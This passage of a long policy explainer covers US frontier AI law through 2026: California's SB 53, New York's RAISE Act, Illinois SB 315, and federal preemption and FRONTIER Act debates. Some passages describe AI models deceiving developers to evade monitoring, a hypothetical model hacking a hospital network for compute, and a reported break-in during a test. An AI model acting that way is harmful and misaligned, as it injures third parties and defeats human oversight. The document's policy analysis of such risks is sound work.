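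OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. OpenAI argued that rules with consequences for national security should be federal, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company.

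Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a stronger objection. She argued that companies might stop releasing the open-weight models that universities study, because developers would share responsibility for what other people did with modified copies. Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning. But most modifications cost far less than that, and the MIT researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's model spent only about $200.

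California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how and where a company used its model, so strict standards would apply even to the basic functions of a large system. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

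Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models looks stronger now that some leading models have taken less than 10^26 operations to train. But that was a reason to broaden the bill, not to veto it, and the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold. His objection that the bill ignored where a model is used is weaker for the dangers the bill addressed, because a model that breaks into other computers during a test can do harm before anyone has chosen a use for it.

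### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to propose a new approach. They finished in June 2025, and Wiener put many of their recommendations into SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relied on transparency. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and described it as a blueprint for other states. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

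The law covers frontier developers, which have passed the compute threshold or started a training run intended to pass it. It places further requirements on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A startup with $100 million in revenue could therefore have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but would not have to publish a safety plan.

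That plan, the frontier AI framework, is the core of the law for large developers. It has to cover ten subjects, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. They include:

- how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it then applies
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators
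- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, including by its own staff
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 leaves each company to decide where its danger thresholds lie and which safeguards are good enough, then requires it to follow the framework it wrote. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not prohibit a clause like OpenAI's, which lets the company loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release.

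Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The basic report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, its release date, the languages it supports, a way to contact the company, and little else. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

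The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security. Where they safely can, they must describe the type of information they removed. They must also keep the full version for five years.

Large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not set a standard for these assessments, so a company that assesses its risks less carefully has less to report.

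A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

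Only the fourth kind can require a report before anyone is hurt or any property is damaged. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

Whistleblower protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have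 dismissed the person anyway. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents is not covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of the annual budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no fine for ignoring them.

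### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model for its own research, and the model runs partly on servers in New York.

- Hour 0: The model breaks into a hospital's network to get more computing power. Nobody notices.
- Hour 5: An engineer sees strange traffic and stops the model. As far as the company knows, nobody is hurt, so this is probably not yet a critical safety incident. It could be one if the logs show that the model deceived the company's monitoring system, but the company makes that judgment first.
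- Hour 12: The hospital calls. Its medication system failed during the break-in, and a patient received a dangerous dose. The company now knows of a loss of control that caused an injury, and the 15 days begin. A cautious company would count from hour 5.
- Hour 36: The hospital's system is still unreliable, which puts other patients in imminent danger. The company must have told a suitable authority, such as the police or a public health agency, within 24 hours of learning this.
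- Hour 60: A manager decides that a nurse's mistake caused the injury and that no report to the state is necessary. A member of the safety team disagrees and can go straight to the attorney general, with legal protection.
- Hour 84: This would be the deadline under New York's law, if it were in force.
- Hour 372: The report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

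Read literally, the 24-hour rule has a serious gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" threatens lives, but a loss of control counts as one only after it has killed or injured someone. Even if the engineer had realised at hour 5 that the model was inside a hospital's medication system, SB 53 might not have required an urgent warning.

The public might never learn which company was involved. The report is exempt from California's public records law, although officials can pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. SB 53 itself would not prohibit the company from restarting the model at hour 13, but if the company's own framework promised to suspend a model after a loss of control, restarting it would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

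### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version went further in some ways than the laws that were later enacted. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, which the later laws did not.

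Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced most of the act's text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The limit for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and for later ones it is $3 million instead of $30 million.

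Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to Capitol News Illinois, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed such a law but had been unwilling to.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
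| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months by default | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
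| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office for registration | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for registration |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |

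The three laws are so similar that a company can largely write one framework for all of them. They differ mainly on deadlines, registration and audits.

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. A company therefore cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company trained an unreleased model in California and used it only there, it would not have to report an incident involving that model to New York.

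Illinois went furthest on outside checks by requiring an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the text that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

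An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own safety framework, which outsiders have struggled to do with voluntary promises. But the audit tests whether the company complied with the law, and the law has each company write its own safety standards, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

### Laws on uses

Most other state AI laws apply to how companies use AI, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced before it took effect, covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. It would have required developers and users of those systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A bank could have been covered for using a small program to score loan applications, while a company training the largest model ever would have had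 no duties until someone used the model for such decisions. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law on chatbots for minors that restricts emotionally manipulative responses, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The two kinds of law can overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. Such a law would regulate development as well as use, even if legislators were thinking only about the finished product.

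### Compliance and challenges in 2026

Little is known about how well companies have complied with SB 53. The published frameworks are the easiest part to check. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic released a framework written specifically for it. The summaries of internal-use risk and the incident reports are confidential, and the first official report on incidents, due on January 1, 2027, will not name companies.

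In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the clearest public allegation of an SB 53 violation. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The framework appeared to require extra protection against misaligned behaviour in such a model. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. No public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

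Whoever was right, the dispute points to a weakness in SB 53. A company that makes precise promises is easier to sue than one that makes vague ones, so the law gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks less specific. New York's amended act is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

California has been more active under older laws. In October the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state was investigating cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In November the state sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

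No court appears to have ruled on any of the three frontier laws, and no developer is publicly known to have challenged one. Developers have had little reason to sue, because they were already publishing frameworks, the fines are small, and two of the laws have not yet taken effect. Musk's company xAI sued over a different California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that statute while the case continued. The federal government could also bring a challenge. Its efforts to displace state AI laws now include a Justice Department task force that coordinates lawsuits, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes.

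SB 53 may also change. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A definition that meets those aims may be less accurate, as the compute threshold has shown. The department can only recommend changes, so any change would need a new statute.

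New York has spent the fall preparing for the RAISE Act. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will administer the act. It had its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The state has budgeted $10.4 million for the work, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports, and large developers will have to cover the office's costs. In November the state opened its registration website and launched a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the frameworks. On November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE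 Act* (2026).

The expertise of the office overseeing each law may matter more than the differences in the laws' wording. An office with a few lawyers can check that a framework exists and covers every required subject, but it would need technical experts to tell whether a company's tests could detect a dangerous model. California assigned the job of receiving reports to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

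### Can a state stop a training run?

None of the three laws lets an official halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. The penalties for breaking SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules are fines.

New York and Illinois come slightly closer to requiring a licence. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not the model's safety, and neither law expressly allows the state to reject a complete statement because of danger. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's attorney general might also ask a court to stop an unregistered company under a general law on repeated illegal business conduct, but the company could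 resolve this by filing the statement.

A company can also bind itself through the promises in its framework. If it promises to pause training when a model shows a certain ability, continuing to train that model would break the law in all three states once their framework rules are in force. The company would risk a fine of $1 million for a first violation. It could instead rewrite the promise and publish its reasons.

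DIGIT can write regulations that require more reporting or publication, but the act does not mention a power to block models. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul's government is studying emergency "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model. That would revive something like SB 1047's shutdown duty.

For now, anyone who wants to stop frontier development in these states has to win a court order under some other law. On November 12 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

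## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

By December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or let outsiders test their models. Members of both parties had proposed such laws, but they disagreed about whether a federal law should displace state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Many Republicans and technology companies favor preemption. Most Democrats and some Republicans do not want to lose the state laws, especially in return for weak federal ones.

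### What Congress has enacted

Congress has passed laws on some uses of AI and on the government's own AI systems. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. On December 1, 2026, the House gave final approval to a bill on permits for energy projects. It would make data center developers pay for power lines and other grid upgrades, at a cost of up to $6 billion a year, according to Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk*. They would also have to report their centers' energy use, but not what they train there.

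The next defense bill will probably add strict export rules. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so all three are likely to become law, but none of them would limit what an American company can train at home.

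### Two attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect the budget, so supporters in the Senate rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

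On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was less unanimous than the vote suggests. A compromise on a five-year ban had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

That November, Republican leaders looked for a way to put similar language into the defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again. Both times, supporters asked members to give up existing state protections before Congress had written any of its own.

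### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal agencies to act against state AI laws in several ways:

- The attorney general would form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would have 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws.
- States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband program, namely the money not needed for building networks. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
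- The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission would consider federal policies that might displace state rules.

Trump wanted a single national framework so that the United States could keep pace with China. His adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states." The order could not do so by itself, but the administration could still sue states under existing federal law or the Constitution and pressure those that wanted federal money.

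The order has produced little in court. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the work at Commerce and both commissions had stalled by spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on its theory that federal law already preempts some state rules. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have encouraged Colorado to choose a lighter law. But the threat did not stop Illinois legislators from passing their frontier bill less than six months after Trump signed the order.

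The administration had a clearer success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a frontier AI bill much like California's SB 53, with added rules to protect children who use chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent, but on February 12 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. The letter had no legal force. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn most of those voters against him.

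### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it across the country. If California requires the developer to train that model differently, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. Congress represents both states. Unlike a state emergency office, federal officials also have classified information about foreign spies and weapons, and they can negotiate with other governments.

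Companies also worry about the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, assuming companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

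Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China. That argument is reasonable for a small company that sells hiring software in 30 states, but much weaker for frontier developers, because only three states have frontier laws and those laws are so similar that one safety plan can largely satisfy all of them. The patchwork could get worse if more states pass laws that require different tests and audits.

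### The case for state authority

Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has not acted. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled on technology, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If Congress preempts these laws, and the new federal office has too few experts or the president does not want to enforce the rules, nobody else can step in.

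States can also try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. The main federal bill of 2026 takes its published safety framework from California and includes an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The adoption of these state rules shows they were politically possible, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they work. If California learns from its first year that 15 days is too long to wait for an incident report, it can change its law without persuading members of Congress from other states.

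The main drawback of state laws is that bad ones, like good ones, can affect people in other states. If one large state wrote a rule that made frontier research much slower without making it safer, companies and customers everywhere would be worse off. This is a good reason for Congress to be able to override a harmful state law, but a much weaker reason to prevent states from making any laws on the subject, particularly before federal rules are in force.

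### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that combined preemption of state law with federal safety rules.

Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check that they were following it. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would also write CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, into law and authorize $300 million for it over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

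In return, states could no longer enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. They could still regulate what happens once a company deploys a model. Both the preemption and the main safety rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

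Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, welcomed serious regulation but not at the cost of state authority. Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also rejected preemption, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

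Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, supported the draft's safety rules but opposed its preemption clause as written. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defended the draft.

Someone could support one half of the draft and not the other, because the main safety rules covered a handful of very large companies, while the preemption clause protected every developer of every AI model. Trahan's office confirmed that the clause would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, and the draft's main safety rules would not have replaced it.

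The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. If a chatbot law forced a company to retrain its model, the state would call the law a rule on deployment, but the company might call it a rule on development. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned on June 16 that the technology industry would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court.

The draft's defenders could fairly say that, unlike the 2025 ban, it offered federal rules in exchange, left most laws on the use of AI alone, and would last three years instead of ten.

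### The FRONTIER Act

The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan. The *Los Angeles Times* column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but expressed doubt that Congress could pass it without weakening it.

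The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
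| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to keep assessing whether its safeguards are good enough |

A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks within 180 days. These requirements could make the bill considerably stricter than California's law, which lets companies choose most of their own standards. But they could also be little more than a list of subjects to cover, since the bill does not specify how demanding they must be.

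The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the police if the incident put someone in imminent danger. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of a model's weights, as an incident even if nobody is hurt. California counts these only if they lead to death or injury, so the federal rule would be much more useful as an early warning. But it would not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and some of the best models are now below that line.

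### The licensed verifiers

An ordinary audit checks whether a company follows its safety framework. The verifier would also judge whether the framework and other safeguards are adequate, because a company can faithfully follow a weak plan. The Commerce Department would license verifiers, which would have to explain their methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would have a right of access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would review its internal use of models as well as the models it releases.

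At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and Commerce at the same time. The company would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that response. By day 30, the company would have to send Commerce its own account of the findings and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill does not directly require the company to follow the recommendations, although Commerce could write regulations requiring it to.

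The bill's legal standard is lenient. A company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $2 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion. If the model's expected benefits were $10 billion, the company could pass without taking the $100 million precaution that would halve the risk. A better test would be whether each further precaution was worth its cost. The bill's test also depends on a probability that nobody can calculate reliably, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

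Verifiers would also have mixed incentives. A company would choose its own verifier and would presumably prefer a lenient one. People harmed in a disaster could not sue a licensed verifier unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The main pressure to be strict would come from the Commerce Department, which would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

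The system would start slowly. Even if Trump had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, Commerce would have had until June 30 to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have had a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Their deadline could easily have fallen in mid-2028, more than halfway through the three-year period in which Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.

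### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." No current federal or state law on frontier AI includes such a power. A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

For example, Commerce might order a company to stop using an unreleased model because officials think it could attack the electricity grid:

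- Day 0: The provisional order takes effect when Commerce serves it. Officials normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
- Day 10: This is the last day for the company to ask for a hearing. The secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- Day 45: The order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding.
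- Day 135: A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary renews it on the basis of new findings.

The company could not ask a court to review the evidence until the final order, though it could bring some constitutional claims earlier. It might therefore have to stop using its most valuable model for six weeks because of one official's decision. But if a court took months to decide, an emergency power could become useless.

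The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is very broad. It covers any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the chance to exist now but allows the disaster to be far off. A cautious secretary could therefore stop a model long before it hurt anyone, but a hostile one could also target a company that had displeased the president. The secretary would have to publish final orders and notify Congress within three days, which would make such abuse easier to detect.

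An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its answers, which would close the distillation loophole. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations carry a penalty of $1 million a day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost a company $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

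The bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of its models, without a hearing. Under the bill, Anthropic could have argued that officials had to use the new procedure instead. Officials might have answered that they were concerned about foreign intelligence services, not a catastrophe, so the bill would not completely rule out another such order.

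### Which state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but it has no expiry date. Section 9 of the bill Obernolte introduced in the House would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the preemption.

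| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | Permanent |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Very large developers only |
| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the company's framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
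| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |

The wording would probably lead to lawsuits. A state could argue that a duty already in force is not "new", although Trahan's office clearly meant to displace such duties. The clause on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. California could therefore lose the power to require reports about efficient models that no federal rule covered.

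A state might still be able to pass a much stronger law, such as the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models in California's vetoed SB 1047, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. Companies would argue that it conflicted with the federal system, and a court might agree. But it would be odd for Congress to displace California's paperwork requirements and leave room for a ban.

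The bill would leave in place state laws on the use of AI, the protection of children and the government's own purchases, which weakens the argument that it would solve the problem of a patchwork of state laws. Many of the 1,134 bills that CCIA counted would have been outside Section 9, so its $600 billion estimate is a poor guide to what this kind of preemption would achieve. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies under the federal law, which partly answers the worry that nobody would enforce it under a passive administration.

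### Rival bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies could not deploy such models without taking part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Government experts would learn about the models directly instead of relying on private verifiers, but the government would have to recruit many more experts.

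Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut those systems down after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

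The AI kill switch bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but it probably would not have covered that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in involved an unreleased model and began in a test. The bill also requires the operator to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so even a released model could go uncovered at first. To prevent similar accidents, a shutdown power has to cover unreleased models.

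### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and from January will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters did not necessarily want rules on frontier research, since someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills could have given the same answer.

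The result has already changed the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *Politico* reported that the new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, also wants federal rules to be a minimum and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

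A federal floor would meet the main objection of the bill's critics, but someone would have to decide which state laws were weaker than the federal one. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than 72 hours. Its $500 million revenue test for large developers is harder to compare with the federal test, which also counts spending. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in spending would have to publish a framework in California but not under the federal bill. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish one only under the federal bill. Trahan had not published the new bill's full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether courts would compare whole laws or individual rules.

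A floor also gives companies less reason to support the bill. The main benefit to them of the original version was freedom from stricter state rules, and they would lose that while keeping the federal duties. They would still benefit if state legislators found the federal law good enough and stopped writing their own.

Little time remained in the old Congress. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined bill, and Lieu wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. Any bill that does not pass by January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

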